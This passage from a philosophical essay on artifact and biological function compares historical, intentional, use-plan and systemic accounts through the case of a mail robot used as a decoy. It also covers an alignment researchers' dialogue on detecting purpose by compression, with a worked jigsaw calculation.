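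Critics object that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for in the seventeenth century, without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan answers that she is offering a *theoretical definition* of function, not an analysis of what people have in mind when they use the word. Her definition is like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, and people could recognise water long before anyone knew its composition. For the same reason, she refuses to test her definition against invented cases, such as an accidental duplicate of a person with no history. This reply seems fair, but it means that the three invented robots cannot support her theory either.

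Millikan can accept what Cummins says about clouds. She thinks he has defined what it is for a thing to *function as* something, the way a rock can function as a paperweight. In her view, clouds can function as rain producers without having a purpose.

### What the designer meant

A simpler account of artifacts leaves out copying and appeals directly to intentions. On this account, something has the function F if somebody designed, made or used it intending it to do F. Artiga points out in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* that the account easily covers inventions, such as the first zip fastener. It also covers things that have never done what they are for, such as amulets against the evil eye.

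The account does less well with useful effects that nobody intended. A totem pole may strengthen a tribe's sense of identity, and the tribe may keep making such poles partly for that reason, even though nobody had this effect in mind. In other cases, the designer intended something else. Artiga says that Spencer Silver, the inventor of Post-it notes, was trying to make a very strong adhesive. If only his intention counted, the function of the adhesive on Post-it notes would be to stick very strongly, which it doesn't do.

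But if any intention is enough, functions become too easy to assign. Artiga imagines deciding in his living room that the Eiffel Tower is a huge bird's nest. He therefore requires that the person have some control over the object, as designers, makers and users normally do.

His own theory combines intention with reproduction. F is a *paradigm* function of an artifact if people have reproduced things of that type partly because they did F, and somebody with control over this one intends it for F. If only one condition is met, F is a marginal function. Hammers meet both conditions, amulets meet only the intention condition, and totem poles (as strengtheners of identity) meet only the reproduction condition. Carrying mail is therefore a paradigm function of the mail robot, while deceiving people across the street is a marginal one, at least until somebody starts building more such robots because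 they deceive people.

### Use plans

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, start from what users do. A *use plan* is a series of considered actions that somebody takes to reach a goal, and that involves handling objects. Making coffee by pouring water into the pot, filling the filter and switching on the machine is a use plan for the machine and for the ground coffee. In their account, the *ICE theory*, a person is justified in ascribing F to an item as its function, relative to a use plan, if and only if:

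- **I.** the person believes that the item can do F, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of this;
- **C.** the person can justify these beliefs by some account of the matter; and
- **E.** the person has passed on the plan and these beliefs to others, or has received the plan together with testimony that its designer holds these beliefs.

They illustrate this with aspirin. People take an occasional high dose for pain or a low daily dose to prevent blood clots. The same tablet is a painkiller relative to the first plan and a blood thinner relative to the second.

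The robot's manual gives a plan for delivering mail, in which the user lays the envelope on the tray with the label towards the camera and presses the green button. The intelligence agency's plan is to fill envelopes with blank paper, address them to rooms on the street side, and send the robot round at ten and at three. Carrying mail is the robot's function relative to the manual's plan, and looking like a mail robot on its rounds is its function relative to the agency's. A plan can exist while nobody is carrying it out, so the robot in the warehouse still has a function relative to the manual's plan.

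But a use plan still ties function to a wider system. Condition I closely resembles Cummins's definition, with the plan in place of the system, since the item again has to contribute to a larger result. The plan also involves more than the robot, since the courier plan works only where somebody writes labels and somebody takes the envelopes, and the agency's plan works only where there are watchers. Kroes (2010), in *Theories of Technical Functions*, accordingly describes function in the ICE theory as a relational property, and adds that theories of this form can make function relative to social groups, practices or systems. On Houkes and Vermaas's account, then, the robot's function is independent of its *present* surroundings but still depends on the kind of system that the plan describes.

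Kroes also distinguishes when someone is justified in ascribing a function from what it is for a thing to have one. The ICE conditions concern justification. Suppose a watcher across the street has learned the courier plan from the manufacturer's manual, along with the designer's word that it works, and has good reason to believe it. The watcher justifiably calls the robot a courier, but does not know what the agency has it for. An explanation of what makes the robot a decoy must include an act that gives it this function, such as the director's decision to use it as cover. Kroes, following Sven Ove Hansson, distinguishes such an *assignment* from a description. Someone who decides to use a cushion as a shoulder rest for a violin assigns a function, while someone who tells a friend what the object in the violin case is for describes one.

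### When maker, buyer and staff disagree

The manufacturer built the front office's robot to carry mail, the intelligence agency bought it to deceive watchers, and the clerks use it to send one another sandwiches. It does all three things well. The accounts differ on what the robot is for, and most need a further principle to yield a single answer or to justify the one they yield.

| Account | What the robot is for | What the account must add |
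|---|---|---|
| Wright's conditions | Carrying mail, if "there" means in existence; deceiving watchers, if it means in the front office | Which kind of presence a function has to explain |
| Proper functions | Carrying mail, and perhaps deceiving watchers | Whether buying a thing counts as selecting it |
| Designer's intention | Carrying mail | Why the designer's intention outranks the owner's |
| Use plans | All three, each relative to a plan | Which plan has priority |
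| Intention and reproduction combined | Mainly carrying mail | How to rank people whose intentions differ |

On a strict reading of Millikan's rough definition, the agency's intention gives the robot no function, because the agency did not produce the robot. It produced only the arrangement by which the robot passes the windows twice a day, and deceiving watchers is the derived function of that arrangement. This would change if the manufacturer noticed that intelligence agencies kept ordering the model because it looked harmless, and built more for that reason. But Dennett, siding with Millikan about the coin acceptor, held that an existing device gained a new function when the Panamanian franchise holder chose it. If choosing counts as selection, the agency's choice gives the robot the function of a decoy.

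Both readings have a drawback. If only making counts, the decoy is not for deceiving anyone, which the design view already implied but most people would deny. This position is consistent, and it is the clearest rival to the relational claim. If buying counts too, the decoy is for deceiving, but function then depends on what the latest owner wanted the robot to do in the owner's organisation. The owner made that choice in the past, but it concerns a containing system.

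The designer's intention seems to deserve priority because it explains the robot's form, including its tray and camera. The agency's intention explains only why the robot is in this building, and the clerks' explains only what it does at lunchtime. So the designer's intention comes first if a function is supposed to explain how a thing is built, and the agency's comes first if it is supposed to explain why the thing is where it is. Kroes allows for both explanations by distinguishing being *for* doing something from being a thing of a certain *kind*. A coin can be for driving screws without being a screwdriver, and the robot can be for deceiving watchers while remaining a mail robot. Anyone who uses this distinction to keep both explanations concedes that what a thing is for can change with the situation, even if its kind does not.

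Houkes and Vermaas rank plans by *proper use*, which means carrying out a plan that has social standing, usually because recognised designers made it. A screwdriver is therefore not a paint-can opener, although people open cans with it. They admit that this does not always give a single answer, since the proper use of the Rhine is cooling industry along some stretches and swimming along others. Similarly, which of the robot's plans is privileged depends on which institution one chooses. Society at large recognises the manufacturer's plan, but the secret plan has authority inside the agency, where an officer who lets the robot miss its three o'clock round can expect a reprimand.

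Mizoguchi, Kitamura and Borgo (2016), in *A unifying definition for artifact and biological functions*, distinguish design, user and systemic contexts, and define each function by a context, a behaviour and a goal state the behaviour contributes to. On this definition, the three descriptions of the robot can all be true. But Mizoguchi and colleagues rely on systemic function to unify organs and artifacts, and systemic function again refers to a containing system.

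### Whether history explains anything now

Christensen and Bickhard argue in *Function as Design versus Function as Usefulness* that a historical theory makes functions *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they have no effects. Two systems could be causally identical and yet differ in function because of their pasts, so having the function cannot make any causal difference. A technician who wants to know why a robot turned left at the lift, for instance, checks the camera, the map and the motors, because neither the purchase order nor the success of earlier models will help. The objection relies on the expectation that a function must exist now and be causally active, which Bigelow and Pargetter describe in *Functions* when they set out the view that there are no functions at all.

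One reply is that past events do have present effects. The robot has a tray because its engineers planned for it to carry mail, and the tray now stops envelopes from falling off. Christensen and Bickhard accept that distant causes can explain a present state. They object that *having* a certain history does not itself cause anything the robot does. They are right about this, but it does not show that history cannot fix function. Whether a mark is a scar also depends on its history, since a scar comes from a wound. Only the tissue pulls at the skin, but a doctor still learns something by finding out that the mark is a scar.

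Millikan's more ambitious reply is that even a description of what a thing is now disposed to do depends on history. She imagines a mouse called Amos, who is disposed to run from cats. He will not run from them underwater, without oxygen or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit, so the description must mean that he runs from cats under normal conditions. These cannot be the average conditions of mice today, because then throwing every other mouse into outer space would make the conditions there normal for Amos. They cannot be the best conditions for him either, because those would include a world without cats. Millikan concludes that they must be something like the conditions in which earlier mice's dispositions helped them survive.

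A robot's normal conditions could instead be those of the building where it works, including its floors, lifts and temperatures. Cummins's followers can therefore specify normal conditions without appealing to history, at least for things that have a place in a working system. The argument is stronger for the robot in the warehouse.

Christensen and Bickhard also argue that selection presupposes usefulness. A new trait must already be useful before selection can favour it, and "useful" is an evaluation, so selection cannot be the source of such standards. A historical theorist can answer that selection needs only a difference in how many descendants organisms leave, which is a causal matter. A trait may also benefit its first owner without having that benefit as its function, just as a robot bought to handle the mail might deter a burglar on its first night.

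Parts with many roles are harder for selection theories to explain. Christensen and Bickhard give the example of leg movement, which helps blood circulate. Passengers who sit still on long flights can develop clots in their legs, but it is unclear whether selection ever favoured calf muscles for helping circulation. Millikan later suggested that a part's effect is one of its functions if another part uses that effect and is present because it was selected for doing so. Christensen and Bickhard reply that if the other part also has many roles, it may be impossible to say that it is present because of this one. The tax agency's robot raises the same difficulty if nobody bought it for its delivery log but staff now rely on the log to trace files. Under a theory based only on the purchase, the log is a useful side effect, although staff would report its loss as a fault.

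### The frog and the fly

Even if history fixes function, there may be several ways to describe the history. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor grants for the sake of argument that natural selection established frogs' habit of snapping at flies and eating them, so that its function might be to catch flies. But a frog will also snap at a pellet flicked past it, because its visual system responds to small dark things that move. Where frogs evolved, such things were mostly insects. One can therefore describe the ancestral frogs' meals as successes either in catching flies or in snapping at small dark moving things. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the mechanism is for catching flies, but not if it is for snapping at small dark moving things.

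*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* traces this *indeterminacy problem* to a 1990 work by Fodor and cites more than a dozen attempts to solve it. The most common reply, according to *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, appeals to the target of selection. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the distinction between selection of and selection for with a toy in which balls drop through small holes. If all the small balls happen to be green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since a small red ball would also drop through. By the same reasoning, snapping would not have spread among the frogs if flies had contained no food, so selection seems to have been for catching food.

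But snapping would not have spread either if flies had been too pale for frogs to see. Both properties made a difference, because frogs got food by responding to small dark things. Sober's distinction excludes properties that played no part, such as the pattern of veins on a fly's wing, but it doesn't help us decide between two properties in the same causal chain.

Some philosophers add a rule for choosing which effect in the chain is the function. Karen Neander, for example, prefers the effect closest to the part itself. A frog that snaps at a pellet may have healthy eyes and nerves, which suggests that its detector is for responding to small dark moving things. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, accepts that what selection has selected for is often vague or ambiguous, but holds that the vagueness is local. The history of selection may not settle whether the frog's tongue is for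 catching flies or small dark moving things, but it does settle that the tongue is for catching things rather than for cooling the frog.

The frog snaps at small dark moving things, which catches flies and so feeds the frog, and each of these effects helped earlier frogs leave descendants. It may be best to say that the history is determinate and the mechanism has several functions, one for each link in this chain. But some links involve more of the frog and its surroundings than others. Responding to dark things involves the eyes and nerves, while feeding involves the stomach and the flies in the pond. Anyone who wants to name *the* function still has to decide how large a system to consider, as on Cummins's account.

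Designers and buyers can sometimes settle what natural selection leaves open, because a person can want only one of two things that always occur together. If the manager asked in a memo for faster delivery of files, the agency did not buy the robot to follow labels, although it delivers every file by following a label. But the manager may also have written that the robot should move files so that cases close sooner and the state gets its taxes. The manager then intended all of these results, and the memo leaves open which is the robot's function and which belong to the agency.

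## Whether a function can be read off the object itself

Suppose the dealer loses the robot's papers, and a technician takes the robot apart without knowing who built it, who bought it or where it worked. She finds a tray with a raised lip, a camera pointed at where a label would be, and software that matches room numbers to a map. She concludes that the robot is for carrying labelled things to rooms. If she can learn this from the object alone, perhaps its function lies in the object after all, and the negative claim is false.

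A July 2024 dialogue between Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth, who work on AI alignment, and the philosopher Steve Petersen explores this possibility. Kumar grants that evolution and designers explain how functional things come to exist, but he asks what about the thing itself makes it functional once it exists. Wentworth argues that these questions are separate because evolution also produces junk DNA that does nothing, so having evolved can't be enough for having a function. This argument doesn't count against Millikan's view, which requires that a thing's predecessors were selected for some effect, because junk DNA wasn't selected for any effect. Kumar's question is still a good one, because the technician's method works without any history.

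### The hammer and the doorstop

Petersen raises the case of a hammer that someone starts using as a doorstop, and Kumar replies that the hammer always had that function too. Kumar thinks something about the hammer's arrangement of matter makes it functional for pounding nails, and presumably for holding doors as well. He leaves open whether a full account would also have to mention an observer or a designer.

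Petersen first takes Kumar to mean something else. On his reading, a part has a function "for itself" when performing it benefits the system the part belongs to, as pumping benefits an animal. A hammer benefits a carpenter, but people don't usually think of it as part of the carpenter. Petersen admits he does not know where that line falls. In a later comment, he separates two ideas that he thinks philosophers, himself included, have persistently confused. A purpose is *original* if no other purpose brought it about, and *intrinsic* if it does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Kumar is looking for intrinsic purpose. A hammer could have that even though its purpose came from a toolmaker and so is not original.

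Petersen restates Kumar's idea as a fact about what the hammer would be good for: very helpful for pounding nails, fairly helpful for holding a door open, and not much help for staying afloat. But these are capacities, which can be described without the word "function". The hammer could hold a door open before anybody tried it, just as the robot could.

Two differences between capacities and functions suggest that the hammer had only a capacity all along. The first is that an object has far too many capacities for all of them to be functions. A commenter on the dialogue mentions a hammer that somebody leaves among the gears of a machine, where it wrecks them. The hammer's hardness and weight suit it well to wrecking gears, so if suitability were enough, wrecking gears would be one of its functions.

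The other difference is in what counts as failure. If a hammer's head is too loose to drive nails, its owner will say that it needs mending, but nobody would call a hammer faulty because its smooth round handle let it roll away when used as a doorstop. *Was This Trip Really Necessary?*, an essay on intentionality, discusses what it means for an object to fail as a hammer. It may fall short of its maker's purpose, or of a standard set by a user, such as someone who tries to drive a nail with a frying pan and finds the pan too unwieldy. The essay points out that both standards depend on somebody who sets them, as would any other, but Kumar needs a standard that comes from the hammer itself.

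He also says that things with functions are in a state that is in some sense very unlikely. Very few arrangements of wood and steel, for example, drive nails as well as a hammer does. This idea is more promising than a list of capacities, but it counts against his own claim about the doorstop, since almost any heavy object will hold a door.

### Jigsaw pieces and driftwood

Wentworth illustrates the idea with a jigsaw puzzle. He guesses that many kinds of alien mind, with no knowledge of human games, would look at the pieces and think they were supposed to fit together. If so, the pieces must have some pattern that all these minds pick up.

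Petersen suspects the puzzle example works only because we know somebody cut the puzzle. He imagines spending decades travelling the world to collect pieces of driftwood that happen to fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. Although the pieces fit, he does not feel that they are supposed to.

Wentworth answers that the pieces of driftwood acquire the purpose of fitting together when Petersen gathers them. They have no such purpose while scattered among all other driftwood, but once they lie in one pile, the pile has that function. Petersen takes this to mean that Wentworth has given up on intrinsic purpose. Wentworth says he has only assigned it to the pile instead of the pieces.

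Petersen then removes the collector and asks whether the same pieces are supposed to fit together if the sea happens to wash them up in a loose heap. Wentworth says any intrinsic answer has to be yes, because the heap is the same whoever or whatever made it. He thinks there is no sharp limit on how far apart the pieces can lie. A tight pile of perfectly fitting pieces is enormously more likely to come from somebody who wanted them to fit than from chance. This difference in likelihood shrinks as the pieces spread out, until they look like any other driftwood.

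### Purpose as a short description

Wentworth turns this answer into a four-step test that uses *compression*, which means describing something in fewer symbols than a plain list would need. The test measures a description's length in *bits*, where one bit settles one yes-or-no choice.

1. Write down the object as data, for example as a list of its parts with their shapes and positions.
2. Look for the shortest program that prints exactly this data without mentioning any objective.
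3. Look for the shortest program of the form "find the *x* that maximises this objective, subject to these constraints". Mathematicians write this as argmax, and the length of the program includes the objective, the constraints and any details that they leave open.
4. Compare the lengths. If the program with the objective is much shorter, it is reasonable to model the object as optimised for that objective.

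No general method finds the shortest program for any given data, so people have to compare the best programs they can think of.

This test agrees with common sense about the hammer. If one assumes that the hammer is as good as possible at driving nails, given the strength of an arm, one can predict a hard flat face, a heavy head and a handle of a certain length. If one assumes that it is as good as possible at holding doors, one can predict some weight, but one would also predict a wedge and no handle. So the test supports driving nails, not holding doors, as the hammer's function, contrary to what Kumar thinks.

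Petersen objects that a rock is compressible too. Its matter holds together, and someone who knew the laws of physics and the conditions in which the rock formed could describe it very briefly, yet it has no function. Wentworth answers that the comparison should start from what we already know. Physicists can state much of physics as an optimisation, the *principle of least action*, but this leaves a great deal unknown about any particular rock. The test is whether a *further* objective would shorten the description of what remains unknown. For an ordinary rock, nothing suggests that one would.

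A soap film is a harder case than the rock. It settles across a bent wire loop into a surface with close to the smallest area the loop allows, so "minimise the area, subject to this edge" describes it in very few bits. Wentworth can say that the shape already follows from what we know about surface tension, so adding the objective saves no bits. But then whether the film has a purpose depends on whether the person describing it knows about surface tension.

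Wentworth also allows for objects that are good without being the best possible, as most real hammers are. He suggests replacing maximization with *quantilization*, which means choosing at random from, say, the best one per cent of options.

Wentworth's own example of an object that passes the test is a neural network trained to play the board game Go. Instead of listing all its weights (the numbers that determine its moves), one could send a message giving the number of layers, the size of each layer and the score engineers used to train it. The weights would still look quite random given this information, so the message would also need a long random string to specify them, but Wentworth expects the whole message to be shorter than the full list. Neither he nor Petersen calculates the saving, though one can do so by hand for a small jigsaw.

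### Sixteen pieces, alone and in a box

Suppose sixteen pieces from the middle of a large jigsaw form a four-by-four square. Each piece has four edges, and each edge has one of sixteen shapes, so it takes 4 bits to specify an edge. Each shape fits exactly one other shape. Everyone knows which way up the pieces go, and a list describes the pieces in an arbitrary order.

A plain list must specify 64 edges at 4 bits each, which takes 256 bits. The square contains 24 inner joints, where two edges meet. A program with the objective "make as many joints fit as possible" needs to specify only one edge at each joint, because the other must match it. This saves 24 × 4 = 96 bits.

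The program also adds bits to the description. Stating the objective and the shape of the grid takes some, say 20. Specifying which piece on the list belongs at which place in the square takes about 44 more, because sixteen pieces can go into sixteen places in about 21 trillion ways. The description therefore shrinks by a net 96 − 20 − 44 = 32 bits, from 256 to 224.

If the same sixteen pieces are mixed into a box of 1,000, where the other 984 have random edges, matching edges still save 96 bits. But the program now needs about 159 bits to pick out the right sixteen and put them in their places, which makes it longer than a plain list.

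| Bits | Sixteen pieces alone | The same sixteen in a box of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list of all edges | 256 | 16,000 |
| Saved at the 24 joints | 96 | 96 |
| Cost of stating the objective | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of finding and placing the pieces | 44 | 159 |
| Net result | Gain of 32 | Loss of 83 |

The change is gradual, as Wentworth said about the driftwood. Each unrelated piece makes the right ones a little harder to find, and the gain disappears when the box holds about 35 pieces. The sixteen pieces themselves have the same edges in the box as on the table, and they would still form a perfect square.

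### The pile and its pieces

The calculation supports Wentworth's claim that the purpose belongs to the pile, because any purpose the test finds is a property of all sixteen pieces together. A single piece has no joints, so a program saves nothing by assuming that the piece fits.

A piece can still have a function in the pile, and one can measure it by removing the piece. Removing a piece from the middle of the square takes away four joints and lowers the gain from 32 bits to 16. Removing a corner piece takes away two joints and lowers the gain to 24. Biologists use the same method when they disable a gene to find out what it does for an organism. *A basic lexicon of telic concepts*, an online essay about purposes, calls this *subtraction* and adds that it presupposes a whole that can fail, such as an organism that has to survive or a sentence that has to make sense.

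A related essay, *telic intuitions in current science*, has an example from grammar. One can ask whether "cat" is a noun without looking at any sentence, but asking whether it is a subject requires a sentence such as "Cat bites man". A jigsaw piece's shape is like being a noun, and its contribution to the square is like being a subject. If somebody moved the middle piece to a pile from another puzzle, it would keep its shape but contribute nothing.

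So if the test is right, it refutes the negative claim for some wholes but supports something close to the relational claim for their parts. Two piles that match atom for atom have the same shortest descriptions, so they always have the same purpose under the test. But a piece's function depends on the pile it is in, so an atom-for-atom copy of it can have a different function in another pile. This is close to Cummins's view of parts, except that which capacity is to be explained no longer depends on what researchers find interesting.

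### What the reader already knows

The figure of 20 bits for stating the objective was a guess, and the gain depends heavily on it. Someone who already knows about jigsaws might need only 5 bits, because "make it fit" is enough, and the gain would then be 47 bits. If they first had to learn what a joint is and why edges might match, they might need 60 bits, which would mean a loss of 8 bits.

Wentworth accepts this. He says the saving depends on everything else an observer already believes, so observers with different background knowledge can see different objects as optimised. His June 2024 essay *What is a Tool?* suggests why tools are especially easy for us to recognise. People's plans often contain the same small gap, such as how to remove a screw, and a screwdriver fills all gaps of this kind. "Removing screws" is therefore a short description for someone whose plans contain screws,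 but anyone else would need a long explanation of threads, slots and wrist movements.

A commenter on the dialogue makes a similar point about hammers. People know what a nail is and that a hammer is held in the whole palm, but even a superintelligence might find this very hard to work out from the hammer alone if it had only ever predicted the structures of molecules.

The length of a program also depends on the language it's written in. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other, so switching languages changes the length by no more than the size of a translator. This hardly matters for a large object, but a translator can easily take up more than 32 bits.

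Purpose is still not a matter of opinion, because once a language and a body of knowledge are given, it is a fact that one program is shorter than another, whether or not anybody has noticed. Kumar likes this result because it gives an objective measure of which patterns are real from an arbitrary starting point. But it doesn't quite answer his question about what in the hammer itself gives it its function, since the test's result also depends on a language and an observer's knowledge.

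Several objectives may also predict an object's structure about equally well. For example, "drive nails" and "hit small hard things with great force" predict nearly the same hammer. Kumar and Petersen independently suggest that this is why a hammer's function is ambiguous, and Petersen notes that it fits Dennett's view that there are no deep facts about what things are for. Selection theories faced the same problem with the frog, so looking at structure instead of history has not removed it.

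### Optimised for something and supposed to do it

Near the end of the dialogue, Petersen wonders whether the account has lost what he originally wanted from it. Modelling a heart as the result of optimisation for pumping may be different from saying that the heart is *supposed* to pump. He wants to be able to say that something was optimised for a task but is not very good at it.

The test can partly accommodate this. If a dog chews one inner edge of the jigsaw so that one of the 24 joints no longer fits, a program can still use the objective and list the chewed edge as an exception. The exception adds about 10 bits to the program, which leaves a gain of about 22. The best description of the damaged pile therefore still contains the objective, much as a broken thing keeps its function.

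But an exception to a rule is not always a failure. A salt crystal is a regular grid of atoms, and the shortest description of a real one gives the grid and then lists the gaps. Nobody thinks that a crystal with a missing atom has failed to do what it is for. Wentworth would presumably say that the grid follows from known physics and needs no objective. This may be right, but then the difference between a gap in a crystal and a chewed jigsaw edge is that only the jigsaw needs an objective to shorten its description. It is unclear why that would make the chewed edge a failure.

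Kumar tries to supply the missing standard by saying that when things work for something we care about, they are supposed to keep working. Petersen isn't sure he follows this. The suggestion also depends on people caring about something, as the essay on failing at being a hammer predicted. Wentworth warns against confusing this standard with a moral one. We can say that the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus has the function of getting into cells without wanting it to succeed.

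### Purpose and context

Abram Demski, who also works on AI alignment, objects to Kumar's whole project in the comments on the dialogue. He does not believe in a purpose that is independent of context, and he says that a hammer is not a doorstop. He argues that things with the same purpose can differ in almost every physical respect. Engineers can build a logic gate from many kinds of component, and programmers can write one algorithm as many different programs. He therefore expects we can say little about the physical make-up of things that have purposes.

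Most of these examples show only that a function does not fix how a thing is built. Kumar can agree, since he claims only that how a thing is built fixes its function. Many different builds could each make something a logic gate, just as many different combinations of coins each make a pound. To refute Kumar, Demski needs an example of the same build having different functions in different contexts.

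Another of his examples is more relevant here. He notes that the symbols of a language are only weakly tied to their meanings, since several words can share a meaning and one word can have several. The printed word "gift" means a present in English and poison in German, and examining the ink can't show which meaning applies.

Demski is more sympathetic to structure in a later post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*. There he distinguishes things that are *historically optimised*, because some past process optimised them, from things that are *structurally optimised*, because assuming an objective is a good way to predict their features. He treats the choice between the two as open. The structural view has a problem, though, because it implies that a random arrangement of gas can mean something. Gas particles pass through so many arrangements that somewhere in the universe some of them will briefly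 spell out "1+1=2".

One might object that assuming a purpose is a terrible way to predict gas. Demski replies that this is true of gas in general but not of that patch at that moment, and that a theory of purpose has to be able to consider things individually. In the jigsaw example, considering only the sixteen pieces in the box and ignoring the rest restores the gain of 32 bits. The two calculations differ by the 115 bits needed to single out those sixteen pieces from the thousand. So whether the pieces have a joint purpose depends on whether the description has to include those 115 bits.

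Demski is unsure, and suggests in a footnote that we may have to understand an object in its context, depending on what we want the theory for. If he is right, Wentworth's test still depends on context. Someone or something has to settle which collection of matter is the object before the counting starts.

### What the robot's build shows

The technician's guess about the robot does well on Wentworth's test. Suppose she assumes that the robot delivers as many labelled envelopes as possible within the limits of door size and battery life. She can then predict that the tray fits an envelope, the camera can see the label, the software can read digits and the charging contacts match the dock. Without that assumption, she would have to list these features as unrelated facts. She can therefore tell from the robot's build that its functions include carrying envelopes and reading labels.

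A robot's function as a decoy can't be read off the robot itself. A program with the objective "make people across the street think that the office is ordinary" would have to add that ordinary offices have mail robots, and then specify what a mail robot is like. It would also need the whole courier program to describe the tray, the camera and the software correctly. The extra lines about the watchers make the description longer and predict nothing more about the robot. The same is true of an objective about testing the staff. Since the robots in the three buildings are identical, this method must classify each one as a courier.

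The technician could identify some decoys by taking them apart. If the robot had a camera housing with no camera in it and a tray too flimsy to hold an envelope, the assumption that somebody wanted it to look like a mail robot would predict its parts much better than the assumption that it was built to carry mail. But such a decoy is a poor one, since a watcher with binoculars might notice that nobody ever puts anything on the tray. Taking apart a more convincing decoy would reveal less about its purpose.

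Someone who thinks function lies in the object can accept all this and say that the robot's real function is to carry mail, while deceiving watchers is only a use. But the success of the technician's method doesn't show that the build makes the robot a courier. A watermark lets a bank clerk recognise a genuine note without being the reason the note is genuine. Similarly, the tray and the camera may be excellent evidence of what engineers designed the robot to do, while its function may still depend on their having designed it for that. Wentworth's test cannot decide between these views, because someone has nearly always optimised an ordinary machine for the task it looks optimised for.

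The technician could discover the decoy if she examined more than the robot. Most of the envelopes in the front office contain blank paper, their labels send the robot past the street windows at regular times, and the people who do the real work sit in rooms without windows. These facts look unrelated until she assumes that somebody arranged the office for people watching from outside. That assumption makes the description of the office much shorter and gives the robot a role in it, just as the square gives each jigsaw piece a place.

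## Where the chain of wider systems ends

The front office gives the robot a role, but the office also has a role in a larger system. It provides cover for intelligence officers, the officers send reports to their agency, and the agency advises a government. The tax agency's robot is part of a similar chain. It carries files for the mail room, the mail room serves the caseworkers, the caseworkers help the agency collect taxes, and the state spends the taxes. One can ask what each system in the chain is for.

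These questions cause trouble only if a thing has to borrow its function, so that it is for something only because the system it serves is for something too. Three claims then conflict:

1. Some things have functions.
2. A thing has a function only if it contributes to a larger system that has a function itself.
3. No series of larger systems goes on for ever or returns to its starting point.

By claim 3, every series has a last system. This system has nothing larger to contribute to, so by claim 2 it has no function. But then the system below it has no function either, and by the same reasoning neither does anything further down the series, including the robot. This contradicts claim 1. Anyone who thinks that some things have functions must therefore reject claim 2 or claim 3.

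The choice matters for the no-privilege claim, that no containing system counts more than the others in determining the robot's function. If something at the end of the chain has a purpose of its own, perhaps only the systems that serve it count. The robot could then have a function that is not relative to a choice of containing system.

### Oxygen and organisms

In *Does Oxygen Have a Function*, Gayon (2013) finds an early version of the problem in Immanuel Kant's work. Kant thought that we can always ask what further end an end serves, but that the series has to stop somewhere. Biologists usually stop at the organism, so they say what a kidney does for an animal but rarely ask what the animal is for.

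Gayon mentions exceptions, such as the castes of social insects, which play different roles in a colony, and animal species that disperse a plant's seeds in an ecosystem. Cummins's account allows functions in both cases because it places no limit on the kind of containing system. On a selection theory, whether these castes and species have functions depends on what natural selection acts on. Ecosystems, for example, do not reproduce, so they do not undergo selection in the ordinary sense.

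In the other direction, biologists go down from organs to cells, sugars and even the iron in haemoglobin. Gayon uses oxygen to test how far down they can go. In an animal's cells, a series of molecules passes electrons along to oxygen, which then forms water. Without oxygen, the cells could extract only a tiny fraction of the energy they get from food.

On Cummins's account, oxygen has a function in respiration even though it comes from outside the animal and isn't part of it. Gayon compares it to light, which isn't an anatomical part of the eye but belongs to the system that explains vision. On a selection theory, oxygen has no function, because selection shaped the proteins that use oxygen, not oxygen itself.

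Wright's two conditions give a third result, that oxygen's function is to release energy. Oxygen is in the blood partly because it combines with haemoglobin, but that is how it gets there, not a consequence of its being there. Releasing energy satisfies both conditions.

So biologists have a usual stopping point at the top of the chain, but where they should stop at the bottom depends on the theory. The stopping point at the top might reflect either what biologists happen to study or something about organisms.

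### If the analyst chooses where to stop

Followers of Cummins reject claim 2. Suppose a dictatorship set up an agency for reasons that nobody remembers. An inspector could still find out how the agency closes cases and what each clerk and machine contributes, and the robot's function in closing cases depends on these facts. Her explanation would then be complete, and asking what the agency does for the state would start a new one.

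On this view, biologists stop at the organism because most of them want to explain how organisms live. Ecologists want to explain forests and lakes, so they continue to wider systems. This view fits the exceptions well and supports the claim that no choice of system is more correct than another.

But, as with the lost files, an analysis does not supply a standard. A caseworker who complains that the robot has brought her the wrong file means that it was supposed to bring a different one. Cummins's account avoids the regress but does not explain "supposed to", and people looked for a source of functions because they wanted that explanation.

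### If a mind supplies the purpose

Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, holds that the chain of wider systems ends with conscious beings. *Screwdriver Philosophy* (Kroes 2003) explains that Searle divides the features of the world into those that exist whether or not anyone is conscious of them and those that are *observer-relative*. A screwdriver would have the same mass and chemical composition if nobody ever thought about it, but it is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one. Searle thinks all functions are observer-relative, including those of organs.

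Kroes lists two conditions that Searle places on functions. If the function of X is to do Y, then:

- X and Y are parts of a larger system that is partly defined by values, purposes or goals; and
- X is supposed to do Y, even if it never does.

The first condition ties function to a containing system, as Cummins does, but also requires that the system involve something somebody values. The second condition explains why the caseworker's complaint makes sense.

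For Searle, the chain ends with *intentionality*, the mind's capacity to represent things. He regards this as a biological feature of some organisms that exists regardless of what any observer thinks. A manager can therefore want cases to close sooner without anyone else assigning her that purpose. The New Republic's *Whatever You Say*, a review of a later book by Searle, describes intentionality in his view as the "unmoved mover" behind language and social institutions.

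This works well for the chain from the robot through the mail room and the tax agency to the state. In Searle's view, institutions depend on minds even more closely than screwdrivers do. A screwdriver can turn screws because of its shape and material, but a ten-dollar bill works as money only because people accept a rule that bills from a certain bureau count as money. Searle calls this kind of function a *status function*. His reply to two critics, *Status functions and institutional facts*, adds that institutional facts exist only insofar as people represent them as existing. A tax agency can demand money because people accept that its officials have this power. So at the end of the chain, the robot's function depends on what people accept.

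Searle can say that functions are observer-relative without making it a matter of opinion that the heart is for pumping blood. He thinks that biologists who assign this function presuppose that survival is valuable. Given this standard, it is a fact that pumping helps an animal survive. Similarly, according to Kroes, whether an object is a screwdriver depends on people's attitudes but is still an objective matter.

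The choice of survival as the standard is harder to explain. Suppose a ratcatcher puts down poison that stops rats' hearts. He wants the rats to die, but he would agree that a poisoned heart no longer does what it is for, so he is not judging the heart by his own values. Searle could answer that the ratcatcher adopts survival as a standard only to explain how rats work. But that doesn't explain why everyone adopts this standard for rats, including people who want them dead. The natural explanation is that something about the rat makes survival the right standard.

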